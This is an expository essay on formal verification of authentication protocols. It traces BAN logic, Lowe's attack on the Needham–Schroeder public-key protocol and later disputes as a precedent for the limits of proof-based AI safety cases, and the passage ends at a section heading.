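# Formal proofs that hold while deployed systems fail: BAN logic as a precedent for AI safety arguments

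## What a formal proof establishes about a real system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Practitioners describe the system and the property exactly, then prove that anything fitting the description has the property. They have done this for the core of an operating system and for the short message exchanges that computers use to identify themselves to one another.

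A formal proof establishes something about a description of a system. How far it also holds for the deployed system depends on how well the description matches that system, and the match has sometimes been poor. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a set of rules for proving that authentication protocols worked, known as BAN logic after their initials. Other researchers later broke some of the protocols that had passed. Some researchers now want proofs to form part of the argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe to use.

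### Protocols, keys and nonces

A security protocol is a fixed sequence of messages by which two parties set up secure communication over a network that other people can tamper with. When someone shops online, for example, a protocol lets their computer check that it has reached the real shop and then encrypt whatever passes between them. Encrypting a message scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long secret number, can read it. In the older kind of encryption, both parties hold the same key. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the owner has the private key that decrypts the message.

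Good encryption does not by itself make a good protocol. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, showed this with an exchange of two messages. Alice (A) wants to send Bob (B) a secret text M and to get it back as a receipt. Write EB for encryption with Bob's public key and DB for decryption with his private key, and likewise for Alice:

1. A → B: A, EB(M), B
2. B → A: B, EA(M), A

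An intruder, Z, intercepts the first message, replaces Alice's name with Z's own and sends it on. Following the protocol, Bob decrypts M, encrypts it with Z's public key and sends it to Z, who learns the secret without breaking any encryption. The protocol can be fixed by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part, where Z cannot change it, so that Alice sends EB(M, A) and Bob answers EA(M, B). Dolev and Yao proved that this version keeps M secret whatever the intruder does. They also showed that an apparent improvement, another layer of encryption around M, lets the intruder read M again.

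In the repaired exchange, M can be any text. Suppose Alice makes it a nonce, an unguessable random number that she generates for this one run. When the number comes back with Bob's name attached, she knows that Bob has answered since she generated it, because a recording of his earlier answers would not contain it. The first electronic car keys used no nonce. Paulson recounts in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that they sent the same secret code every time, so a thief who recorded the signal once could open the car whenever he liked.

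### Formal models and their premises

Even a two-message protocol allows a great many runs, because an intruder can hold several conversations at once and insert pieces of one into another. Dolev and Yao thought informal arguments about these runs were too prone to error, so they offered a formal model, which is a mathematical description that a proof can be about. In their model, EB and DB are symbols that cancel when one is applied directly after the other. The model leaves out bits, arithmetic and computers. Replacing a real system with a simpler description like this is called idealisation.

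They also needed a specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved. Their specification was that no sequence of operations available to the intruder turns any message on the network into M. For the simplest protocols, in which the parties only encrypt and decrypt, they proved that the specification holds if and only if two conditions are met. Every message must include a layer of encryption under one of the two parties' public keys, and neither party may apply a private key when composing a reply without also applying the matching public key. In the exchange above, Bob breaks the second condition by applying DB and then EA, but never EB, which lets strangers use him to decrypt messages.

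A proof takes its premises as given. Dolev and Yao's premises describe a "perfect public key system", in which nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public keys, everyone can look up every public key, and only the owner knows the private one. The general premise is perfect cryptography, which means that without the key, nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message, or forge or alter one. Paulson defends this premise by arguing that no protocol could be secure if encryption were not perfect, and that the attacks of interest to a protocol designer are those that bypass the encryption. It is still an idealisation. In *Proving Security Protocols Correct*, Paulson points out that with RSA, the best-known public-key system, multiplication commutes with encryption, so someone without the private key can do meaningful arithmetic on encrypted messages. A model that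 assumes perfect cryptography cannot represent such arithmetic.

Proofs that assume perfect cryptography also assume a standard opponent, the Dolev–Yao attacker, who can read, block, alter and send any message but cannot break the encryption. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) describes a network where every message passes through this attacker, who may not try even a statistical analysis of the encrypted text. The attacker is also a legitimate user with his own keys. An analyst who allows this gives up the honest-participant premise, which is that everyone who legitimately takes part in a protocol follows its rules. Gavin Lowe's attack on a protocol proved in BAN logic relied on a legitimate participant who broke those rules.

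Researchers have tried to discharge the premise of perfect cryptography, that is, to support it by a further proof or by evidence. *Models and Proofs of Protocol Security* (Abadi, Blanchet and Comon-Lundh, 2009) describes a descending series of models. The highest model assumes secure channels. Lower models treat ciphers first as black boxes and then as computations on strings of bits, and still lower ones include the time and electrical power those computations use, which some clever attacks exploit. Certain theorems extend a proof from the black-box model to the bit-level model. The theorem that Abadi and colleagues use has its own premises, including one they call quite unusual, that the attacker can create keys only by the official procedure. Where that premise fails, some protocols are secure in the black-box model but insecure in the bit-level one. Discharging the premise of perfect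 cryptography therefore introduces other premises, though these are more specific and a cryptographer can examine them.

Two kinds of program do most of the checking. A model checker searches every reachable state of a formal model for one that violates the specification. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, which for a protocol are the steps of an attack. The model has to be small enough for the search to finish. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe ran the model checker FDR on a system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. FDR found no attack on his repaired protocol at that size, but the search didn't cover larger systems, so Lowe had to prove by hand that an attack on any of them would imply an attack on the small one.

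A machine-checked proof is one in which a program has checked every step, and it can cover systems of any size. Paulson used the program Isabelle to prove that each new message in a run, whoever sends it, preserves the desired property, so the result holds for any number of participants, however often they take part. Mechanical proofs are harder than proofs on paper, Paulson remarks, because somebody has to justify even the obvious steps. A proof checker works only on the formal model, so it cannot detect a weakness that the idealisation has left out.

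### Safety cases and the two kinds of doubt

Engineers who have to persuade a regulator need more than a theorem about a model. They usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice formally, in 1965, and AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have now written safety cases into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI versions tend to rest on developers not finding dangerous behaviour just before release, whereas an aircraft maker would argue from decisions made throughout the design.

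*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A formal proof is one sort of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and records from the field. It fits best in a case for a system that engineers built to a full specification and did not change afterwards. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers are rarely in that position, because they discover much of what a system can do after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's AI system may find that it has changed without notice.

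A formal proof supports only part of the safety case in a small example from Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), which concerns a control system with three hazards. Formal verification eliminates the first. For the other two, engineers estimate a probability by working backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Rushby wrote the whole case out in logic and had a theorem prover check that the conclusion followed. The prover also listed what the conclusion depended on, including several matters of human judgement, such as whether this was the appropriate claim to make about the system and whether there were any hazards beyond the three, which the proof about the first hazard could not establish.

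In a later paper, *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), Rushby divides all doubts about such a case into two kinds. Logic doubt is doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubt is doubt about whether the premises are true of the system and its surroundings, and whether the formal conclusion means in the world what its readers take it to mean. Automated checking can largely remove logic doubt but does not reduce epistemic doubt. Rushby illustrates this with a machine-checked version of the ontological argument, a formally correct proof of the existence of God. The proof will persuade few readers that God exists, and most will re-examine its premises instead.

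For ordinary software, the line between the two doubts is often close to the verification boundary, which separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts that people trust without one. A typical proof shows that program code meets the written software requirements. The requirements themselves lie outside the boundary, as do the hardware and usually the compiler. Rushby reports that every software-related incident in commercial aviation had originated in faulty requirements for the larger system, or in a mismatch between those and the software requirements. This is partly because the people who check aircraft code remove other errors before they cause incidents, but the problems that remain are epistemic.

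Engineers can prove that a backup mechanism will keep a system running as long as no more than a certain number of components fail, and they fail only in certain ways. Rushby observes that many such systems go down because a component failed in some other way. He recommends proving what follows from the premises, then separately estimating how likely the premises are to be true.

### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

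Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the sum that joins the two. They were writing about scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. A figure like that is the probability of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound, and the probability that anyone cares about has to take in the other possibility as well. An argument can be unsound, on their account, through an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a mistaken calculation. Machine-checking all but rules out the last. What is left is the chance that a premise is false, and for a proof the formula becomes:

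P(harm) = P(harm | premises true) × P(premises true) + P(harm | premises false) × P(premises false)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose engineers have proved that a system will cause harm with a probability of at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that a premise of the proof is false. The first product is at most 0.000001 × 0.99, or 0.00000099. The second is 0.01 times the probability of harm when the premise is false. The proof doesn't limit that probability, so without other evidence it could be as high as 1. The best guarantee anyone can give is therefore that the overall probability of harm is at most 0.01000099, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the bound in the theorem.

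A stronger theorem would hardly help. Even if the engineers had proved a bound of one in a billion, or proved harm impossible, the overall bound on the chance of harm would still be about 1%. Knowing how likely harm is when the premise is false would help far more. If a second safeguard kept the chance of harm to one in a thousand in that case, the overall bound would fall to about eleven in a million.

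The 1% is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower, as it apparently was in a case Ord and colleagues discuss. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, began work, physicists calculated that the risk of its destroying the Earth was under two in a billion per year. It had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They repaired the argument and arrived at a risk lower than the original figure. A safety argument can therefore have a false premise without a disaster following. This is less reassuring in computer security, because attackers look for the premise that fails.

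Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is already tiny, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. Some chance of error always remains, but they think a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses can reduce it. The remaining chance that both are wrong may be small enough to accept, given the stakes.

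None of this determines what probability to assign to a premise. Protocol analysts could assume perfect cryptography partly because other specialists spent their careers designing ciphers that came close to it. Is the history of BAN logic a reason not to rest AI safety cases on idealised proofs? And what assumption about an AI system would correspond to perfect cryptography?

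## The Needham–Schroeder protocol: BAN logic's proof and Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols by which two people on a network could confirm each other's identity. They warned at the end that such protocols were "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal use was unlikely to reveal, and encouraged other researchers to look for ways to verify them. Eleven years later, Needham and two colleagues introduced BAN logic for this purpose. They used it to analyse several protocols, including the public-key protocol from the 1978 paper, which Gavin Lowe broke in 1995.

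The full protocol has seven messages. In four of them Alice and Bob ask a trusted server, S, for each other's public keys and receive the answers. The remaining three do the authenticating. With EB again standing for encryption with Bob's public key and EA for encryption with Alice's, they are:

1. A → B: EB(Na, A)
2. B → A: EA(Na, Nb)
3. A → B: EB(Nb)

Alice makes up a nonce, Na, and sends it to Bob with her name. Only Bob can decrypt the message, so when Na comes back she concludes that he has just answered her. Bob's nonce, Nb, gives him the same assurance about Alice. Nobody else should have learned either number, so Alice and Bob can treat the nonces as shared secrets and quote them in later messages to show who sent them.

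### The constructs and rules of BAN logic

Paulson recalls in *The Descent of BAN* that protocol verification looked intractable before 1989 because real systems were too complicated and the formal treatments were unusable. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) made it manageable by leaving the intruder's moves out of the formal model. Their logic describes only what each honest participant is entitled to believe as messages arrive.

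Five constructs do most of the work. P and Q stand for any participants and X for any statement:

- **P believes X**: P is entitled to act as though X is true.
- **P sees X**: someone has sent P a message containing X, and P can read it.
- **P said X**: at some time, perhaps long ago, P sent a message containing X, and P believed X when sending it.
- **P controls X**: P is an authority on X, and others should trust P about it. A server that makes keys, for example, controls statements about which keys are good.
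- **fresh(X)**: nobody sent X in any message before the present run of the protocol.

BAN logic also has notation for stating that K is a good key for P and Q, that K is P's public key, and that X is a secret that only P and Q know. Each statement allows for other parties whom P or Q trusts.

Three rules turn what a participant sees into what the participant believes. One of them, the message-meaning rule, identifies the sender and has three versions. In the first, if P believes that K is a good key for P and Q, and P sees X encrypted with K, then P believes that Q said X. The second covers public keys, where encryption with Q's private key serves as a signature. The third covers shared secrets. If P believes that only P and Q know Y, and P sees X accompanied by Y, then P believes that Q said X.

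An intruder may be replaying a message recorded earlier, so knowing who sent it does not show that the sender still believes it. BAN logic divides time into the present run and everything before it, and it does not assume that participants still believe what they believed in the past. The nonce-verification rule is the only rule that leads from "said" to "believes". If P believes fresh(X), and P believes that Q said X, then P believes that Q believes X.

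Under the jurisdiction rule, if P believes that Q controls X and that Q believes X, then P believes X. A few minor rules let a participant split a message into parts and treat a whole message as fresh if any part of it is fresh.

The rules assume perfect cryptography and honest participants, so the logic cannot represent a participant who lies. By definition, anyone who says X believes X at the time, and the nonce-verification rule would be unsound otherwise.

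An analysis has four steps:

1. Rewrite the protocol's messages as statements.
2. Write down the premises, such as who holds which keys and whom they trust.
3. Attach to each point in the protocol the statements that hold there. After a message arrives, everything that held before still holds, and the recipient also sees the message.
4. Apply the rules to find out what each participant ends up believing.

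Analysts may go round again if they discover that they need another premise.

The proof begins by idealising the protocol, which means rewriting its messages as statements. Suppose Alice sends Bob her name and a key, both encrypted. The transmitted message is two strings of bits, and the idealised message is the statement "this is a good key for Alice and Bob". Burrows and colleagues' guideline is that such a rewriting is legitimate if anyone who receives the real message may deduce that its sender must have believed the statement. They acknowledge that one message alone is not enough to judge this, because its meaning depends on the whole protocol. They still regard the idealised version as the clearer specification, and the usual notation as merely one way of encoding it.

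### A derivation, line by line

Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a shorter version of *A Logic of Authentication* in a journal in 1990. It includes a worked derivation from Kerberos, a protocol developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Kerberos the server shares one key, Kas, with Alice and another, Kbs, with Bob. When Alice wants to talk to Bob, the server makes a new key, Kab, for the two of them. It sends Kab to Alice with the time, T, and an encrypted copy of the key that she can pass on to Bob.

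Write {X}K for X encrypted with the key K, and G for the statement that Kab is a good key for Alice and Bob. The server's idealised message is {T, G, {T, G}Kbs}Kas, and Alice's reasoning goes like this:

1. A sees {T, G, {T, G}Kbs}Kas. *The message has arrived.*
2. A believes that Kas is a good key for A and S. *Premise.*
3. A believes S said (T, G, {T, G}Kbs). *Message-meaning, from lines 1 and 2.*
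4. A believes S said (T, G). *Part of line 3.*
5. A believes fresh(T), and therefore fresh(T, G). *Premise, and the rule that one fresh part makes the whole fresh.*
6. A believes S believes (T, G). *Nonce-verification, from lines 4 and 5.*
7. A believes S believes G. *Part of line 6.*
8. A believes S controls G. *Premise: Alice trusts the server to make keys.*
9. A believes G. *Jurisdiction, from lines 7 and 8.*

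Alice now has a key she is entitled to use with Bob. Line 5 of the derivation holds only if her clock agrees with the server's, and Burrows and colleagues remark that some Kerberos installations did not include the check this requires.

A derivation that gets stuck can also be informative. The Andrew system had a protocol in which Bob sends Alice a new key in the fourth message. Burrows and colleagues could derive only that Bob once said the key was good, because the message contains nothing that Alice knows to be fresh. An intruder could therefore record the message, obtain the old key by some other means, and then replay the message. Adding Alice's nonce to the message fixes this. Burrows and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the draft of X.509, an international standard, one of them while they were still idealising the messages. BAN logic was thus a working tool for finding flaws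 when they applied it to Needham's own protocol.

### The proof of the public-key protocol

Burrows and colleagues drop the two requests to the server, which go unencrypted and so prove nothing. The server's signed replies become the statements "Kb is Bob's public key" and "Ka is Alice's public key". In the 1990 version, the other three messages become:

1. A → B: EB(Na)
2. B → A: EA("Nb is a secret between A and B", accompanied by Na)
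3. A → B: EB("Na is a secret between A and B", accompanied by Nb)

The idealised versions of messages 2 and 3 contain much more than the real messages, which carry only nonces. Burrows and colleagues justify the additions by arguing that nobody would send these messages without holding the corresponding beliefs.

Burrows and colleagues list fifteen premises. Alice and Bob each know their own public key and the server's. The server knows all three keys, and Alice and Bob trust it to report keys correctly. Each believes that their own nonce is fresh. Each also believes that the message reporting the other's public key is fresh. Burrows and colleagues call this last assumption surprising and describe it as a weakness in the protocol, since an intruder could replay an old message containing a key he has since broken. They suggest adding timestamps.

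The two remaining premises are that Alice believes Na is a secret between her and Bob, and that Bob believes Nb is a secret between him and Alice. Burrows and colleagues say only that each party believes its own nonce to be fresh and secret. Both nonces travel across the network during the run, so whether they stay secret depends on how the protocol behaves. BAN logic cannot prove that they do.

With those premises in place the proof is short. From the server's replies, Alice and Bob learn each other's public keys. When Bob receives message 3, he sees a statement accompanied by Nb, which he believes only he and Alice know, so the message-meaning rule for secrets tells him that Alice said it. Nb is fresh, so by nonce-verification she believes it now. The same reasoning works for Alice when she receives message 2. The final beliefs are:

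- A believes that Kb is B's public key.
- B believes that Ka is A's public key.
- A believes B believes that Nb is a secret between A and B.
- B believes A believes that Na is a secret between A and B.

The last belief is the one that Lowe's attack makes false.

### The attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered a network that has a dishonest member. Call him Charlie, or C. He has his own name and public key like everyone else, and Alice has some ordinary reason to contact him. Charlie uses her run with him to carry on a second run with Bob, in which he poses as Alice. Write C(A) for Charlie posing as Alice:

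1. A → C: EC(Na, A)
2. C(A) → B: EB(Na, A)
3. B → C(A): EA(Na, Nb)
4. C → A: EA(Na, Nb)
5. A → C: EC(Nb)
6. C(A) → B: EB(Nb)

Alice opens the first run in step 1 by sending Charlie a nonce, Na. In step 2 he decrypts it, encrypts it again with Bob's key and opens the second run in Alice's name. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply in step 3, which is addressed to Alice, so he forwards it to her unchanged. Alice expects a reply from Charlie containing Na and a new nonce, so she takes Bob's nonce, Nb, to be Charlie's. In step 5 she returns Nb encrypted with Charlie's key, which lets him read it. In step 6 he uses it to complete the run with Bob, who believes he has been talking to Alice.

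Charlie breaks no encryption during the attack. He decrypts two messages, both of which Alice encrypted for him. The assumption of perfect cryptography holds throughout, so a stronger cipher would not have helped.

The premises about secrecy are the ones that fail, one after another. In step 2 Charlie passes on a nonce that Alice reasonably believed only the two of them would know. She then mistakes who composed the message she gets in step 4, so she gives Bob's secret away in step 5, even though she has followed the protocol exactly. Bob believes that she regards Na as a secret she shares with him, but she regards it as one she shares with Charlie.

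The harm from the attack depends on how Alice and Bob protect their later messages. Needham and Schroeder had suggested either signing the messages or numbering them from a starting point based on the nonces, which an intruder was not supposed to know. After the attack, Charlie knows both nonces. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can quote them in an instruction to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Signatures would prevent that, but Bob would still wrongly believe that Alice had opened a session with him, as Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory observed the next year.

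Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes EA(Na, Nb, B). When Charlie forwards it, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and stops. Lowe presents this as a case of a principle that Abadi and Needham had themselves published in 1994, that a message should name a participant explicitly if its meaning depends on who that participant is. The idealised protocol already included Bob's name, in the statement "Nb is a secret between A and B", but the real message, EA(Na, Nb), contained no names. The idealisation therefore supplied the information whose absence made the attack possible, and it was a legitimate reading of the message only if everyone on the network was honest.

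### The search and the small-system theorem

In his 1995 letter, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. A year later he proved this and explained how the model checker FDR can find the attack.

In Lowe's small formal model, Alice is the initiator and Bob the responder, and each can take part in one run. The intruder is a Dolev–Yao attacker who remembers the nonces he learns, builds new messages from them, and replays encrypted messages he cannot read. Because he is also a user of the network, Alice may start a run with him.

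Lowe used FDR to check this system against two specifications. The protocol met the first, which requires that Alice commit to a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in a run with her. It failed the second, which requires that Bob commit to a session with Alice only if Alice has begun a run with him. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob could commit although Alice had never tried to reach him. The first event is a request that Alice connect to the intruder. The rest of the attack depends on this event, which could not have occurred in a model where the intruder was only an outsider.

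FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in this small system. To extend that result to every larger system, Lowe analysed how an intruder can answer a nonce challenge, a message containing a new nonce that somebody must send back. His theorem assumes that nobody can mistake an encrypted part of message 1 for part of message 2, that all runs have the same form, that the intruder learns no new keys, and that honest participants always choose new nonces. Under these conditions, the intruder has only two ways of answering. He can get what he needs from the challenge itself, or he can replay an encrypted part of it as the message with the same number in another run and get what he needs from a later message in that run.

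Suppose the intruder wants to impersonate Bob to Alice. He can't decrypt her challenge, EB(Na, A), so he has to replay it as message 1 of another run. Only Bob can respond in that run, because the message is encrypted with Bob's key. The attack would therefore need one run by Alice and one by Bob, and FDR had already searched that system and found no attack.

To impersonate Alice to Bob, the intruder must answer Bob's challenge, EA(Na, Nb, B). He can't decrypt it, so he must replay it as message 2 of a run that Alice has begun. Because the message contains Bob's name, she will accept it only if she began that run with Bob. In that case she is trying to reach Bob, and Bob has not been deceived. Lowe adds that several intruders can achieve no more than one, because any attack they had would still work if they all used the same name, key and nonce.

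This proof also assumes perfect cryptography, including that nobody can alter an encrypted message before replaying it. Lowe warns that this can be false when a system uses cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, because an intruder may be able to split one encrypted message into several valid ones. The proof does not apply to such a system. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later removed the need to assume perfect encryption for this protocol by proving that the repaired version withstands active attacks when built from standard encryption methods that have their own security proofs.

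### A second tool

Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* (1996), reproduced the attack with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a program built to analyze protocols. While FDR works forwards from the start of a run, the Analyzer starts from an insecure state, such as Bob accepting a nonce that Alice never sent, and works backwards to check whether that state is reachable. It places no limit on the number of runs or participants, so it needs no separate theorem about small systems. Instead, the user has to prove, with the program's help, that large classes of states are unreachable, until the remaining search is small enough to finish. Meadows never completed the search for attacks on Bob in the original protocol, although it did find Lowe's attack.

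Both tools gave the same result for the repaired protocol. For the version closest to Lowe's, the Analyzer examined 57 states in under two minutes for one specification and 128 states in about four and a half minutes for the other. FDR examined 251 states for each and took about thirty seconds. Meadows regards the agreement as independent confirmation that Lowe's hand proof hid no errors or assumptions. She considers this useful because people who analyse protocols by hand easily let their idea of what should happen obscure what does happen.

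The Analyzer also found attacks that Lowe's model excluded. In one, the intruder sends Alice one of Bob's encrypted messages when she expects a nonce and a name. She mistakes Bob's nonce for a name and asks the server, unencrypted, for that person's public key, which reveals the nonce to anyone listening. This attack needs no dishonest member, but it works only if Alice cannot tell a name from a nonce. Lowe, like Burrows, Abadi and Needham, had assumed she could. Paulson is scathing about much of the literature on such confusions, since in practice a nonce has a fixed length and rarely fits where something else belongs. Meadows defends studying them because they show where a programmer has to get the format right. Lowe's repair happens to block them too, because it gives the three messages different numbers of parts.

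### Whether the proof was incorrect

Lowe notes that the protocol was published 17 years before anyone broke it, and that the 1989 BAN paper contains "an incorrect proof" of it. Meadows, more cautiously, puts "proven" in quotation marks. She explains that the logic assumes that participants do not divulge secrets, while the attack relies on an intruder who is willing to do so.

Burrows and colleagues had said in their introduction that they allow for hostile intruders but make no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy participant or to detect the unauthorised release of secrets. Elsewhere in the 1989 version they note that none of their protocols tries to cope with malice by one of the parties, who could always give the keys to somebody else. Needham and Schroeder were also open about this limit in 1978. Their intruder can alter, copy, replay and forge messages anywhere on the network, but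 they offer their services to "principals that choose to communicate securely", which does not describe Charlie. Anderson and Bond say that Needham and Schroeder claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders with the shared-key protocol in the same paper.

This is the honest-participant premise. Paulson argues that the attack is impossible for the intruder Needham and Schroeder described, and that the protocol therefore meets its goals. He knew Needham, who was "jolly annoyed" by the talk of an attack. In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson calls the episode a classic case of disagreement over working assumptions, because all criminals were outsiders in the traditional threat model and researchers had only recently recognised the danger from corrupt insiders.

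Paulson is right about the logic. Every step in the derivation is valid and would have passed a machine check. In Rushby's terms, the doubt was epistemic. "Incorrect" is a fair description only if the theorem was supposed to cover a network with dishonest members, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham had written that it did not.

The claim that nobody at the time was concerned about insiders is harder to accept. The intruder in Dolev and Yao's 1983 paper was a registered user with his own public key, and Burrows and colleagues cite that paper in the sentence that excludes the release of secrets from their analysis. Their analysis of X.509 also contains an attack by an insider. The intruder, C, replays an old message from Alice to Bob, receives Bob's new nonce, and gets Alice to begin a run with C. C presents Bob's nonce as his own, Alice signs and returns it, and C uses her reply to convince Bob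 that C is Alice. To prevent this, Burrows and colleagues suggest putting Bob's name in the last message. Lowe's attack and repair followed almost the same pattern five years later.

BAN logic exposed the X.509 flaw because the insider exploited a message that contained nothing fresh, so the derivation could not be completed. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, everything Bob receives in the three-message exchange is fresh. The only problem is that Charlie knows a secret, and the proof in BAN logic started from the assumption that it was safe. Paulson thinks it was defensible to assume that a protocol would not reveal secrets, because cryptanalysts already knew how to investigate that. But to find the flaw in this protocol, they would have had to consider an intruder with an account on the network. If anyone investigated the protocol's secrecy before 1995, they did not find the flaw.

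The exclusion was therefore in print, but it was easy to overlook. Burrows and colleagues had opened with a list of questions they hoped to answer, the first of which was "Does this protocol work?" A reader who took away a simple yes would have had no reason to ask who else might be using the network. Paulson says that almost nobody seems to have noticed the assumptions Needham and Schroeder had declared.

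In his 1999 *Keynote Address*, Needham described the matter as a change in the setting and purpose of protocols, and recalled that the 1978 paper had assumed participants who worked as they were supposed to. That assumption may have been reasonable for the users of one organisation's network. It was much less reasonable by 1996, when Lowe was urging people to get protocols right because of the growing commercial use of the internet, where Alice might well open a session with a stranger.

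## The Otway–Rees and Nessett disputes and the decline of BAN logic

Critics published counterexamples to BAN logic in 1990 and 1993, before Lowe's attack, and had worked them out by hand. The arguments over those examples were about whether to blame the rules, the premises or the idealisation. People often say that researchers abandoned BAN logic because model checkers found numerous bugs in protocols that had passed its analysis. That account fits Lowe's attack but not the earlier counterexamples.

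### Nessett's protocol and the rejoinder

In 1990 Nessett published a protocol that gives away its own key and still passes. Syverson and Cervesato set it out in full. Alice makes up a key, Kab, and sends it to Bob under her signature. He replies with a nonce encrypted with the new key. With DA standing for the use of Alice's private key, the messages are:

1. A → B: DA(Na, Kab)
2. B → A: {Nb}Kab

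Anyone can undo the signature with Alice's public key, so anyone who sees message 1 learns Kab. Nessett idealised message 1 as DA(Na, G), where G is the statement that Kab is a good key for Alice and Bob, and message 2 as {G}Kab. The premises were that Bob knows Alice's public key, believes that Na is fresh and trusts her to choose keys, and that Alice believes G and believes it is fresh. Bob then reasons as follows:

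1. B believes A said (Na, G). *Message-meaning, from Alice's signature.*
2. B believes A believes G. *Nonce-verification, because Na is fresh.*
3. B believes G. *Jurisdiction, because Bob trusts Alice to choose keys.*

When Bob's reply arrives, similar steps lead Alice to believe that Bob believes G. The protocol therefore meets all the usual goals of a BAN proof, even though its key is public. Nessett argued that this happens because the logic covers who receives a key but not who must be kept from receiving it.

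Burrows, Abadi and Needham replied that they had excluded the release of secrets from their analysis. They argued that Alice's publishing Kab in her first message contradicts the premise that she believes it is a good key, and that no logic can prevent absurd premises from leading to absurd conclusions.

In 1991, Syverson accepted the reply as far as it went, since a logic guarantees only that true premises lead to true conclusions. But a counterexample is meant to be obvious, and someone could use the same form of argument where the mistake is harder to see. Analysts therefore need some way, outside the logic, to decide which premises to allow. Presumably Alice should believe a key is good only if she has reason to think so and no reason to think otherwise, but Syverson objected that this "is also what we are trying to determine how to do".

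Syverson and Cervesato later concluded that Nessett's example had exposed neither a logical error nor a practical vulnerability. That is a fair judgment of the example alone, but the BAN proof of the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol relied on secrecy premises of the kind Syverson was worried about. Nobody dismissed those premises as absurd, and they stood for another five years.

### A careless server

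The second dispute was about a protocol that its designers meant people to use. Otway and Rees published it in 1987, and it was the first one that Burrows and colleagues analysed in their paper. Alice and Bob share the keys Kas and Kbs with a server, S, and want a new key, Kab, for talking to each other:

1. A → B: M, A, B, {Na, M, A, B}Kas
2. B → S: M, A, B, {Na, M, A, B}Kas, {Nb, M, A, B}Kbs
3. S → B: M, {Na, Kab}Kas, {Nb, Kab}Kbs
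4. B → A: M, {Na, Kab}Kas

M is another number that Alice makes up, and it appears in every message of the run. Bob can't read the part that Alice encrypted, so he forwards it to the server with a matching part of his own. The server decrypts both, checks that they agree, and makes Kab. It encrypts one copy for Alice and one for Bob, each with that person's nonce, and Bob passes Alice's copy on. Burrows and colleagues, who had also checked the detailed deductions mechanically, derived that Alice and Bob both end up believing Kab is a good key for the two of them.

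Boyd and Mao (1994), in *On a Limitation of BAN Logic*, argued that an analyst could easily use the logic to approve unsound protocols, and offered two attacks as evidence. They had presented the paper at a conference the year before, where Paul van Oorschot of Bell-Northern Research replied to it.

In the first attack, Charlie is a registered user who shares a key, Kcs, with the server. He intercepts message 2, changes the unencrypted name B to C, and replaces Bob's encrypted part with {Nc, M, A, B}Kcs, which contains his own nonce but still names Alice and Bob. The server uses the unencrypted names to look up the keys. It decrypts both parts, finds the same two names in each, and sends the new key encrypted with Kcs. Charlie now has the key that Alice expects to share with Bob.

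The attack works only on a server that compares the encrypted parts with each other but not with the unencrypted names. A server that makes both comparisons will detect that C does not match B, and stop. An analyst using BAN logic discards all unencrypted text during idealisation, so the analysis is the same for both servers. Boyd and Mao considered this a defect in the method.

van Oorschot, in *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic “failures”*, blamed an unchecked premise. The proof assumes that Alice believes the server controls statements about which keys are good for her and Bob. In accepting this, she leaves it to the server to make sure that the other party really is Bob. The careless server does not do that job, so the premise is false and the proof doesn't apply. Van Oorschot gave the logic credit for making analysts write such premises down. A more detailed analysis, he added,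 would replace this one with a proof that message 2 allows the server to authenticate Bob. To construct that proof, somebody would first have to specify exactly what the server checks.

He was right about the logic, but Burrows and colleagues had written in their paper that the server checks whether M, A and B "match in the encrypted messages". Read literally, this describes the careless server. They had stated the premise and described a server for which it was false within a few pages of each other, and did not connect the two.

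Writing premises down had worked better for Needham and Schroeder's other 1978 protocol, in which the parties share keys with a server. Bob receives the new key in a message that contains nothing he knows to be fresh, so the BAN derivation cannot continue unless he assumes that the key is new. Burrows and colleagues called this assumption dubious and said the protocol's designers had not realised they were making it. Denning and Sacco had shown in 1981 that an intruder who obtains an old key can exploit the assumption. It looked odd once somebody wrote it out, whereas trust in the server looks routine because every protocol with a server needs it.

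### A simplification that the logic recommended

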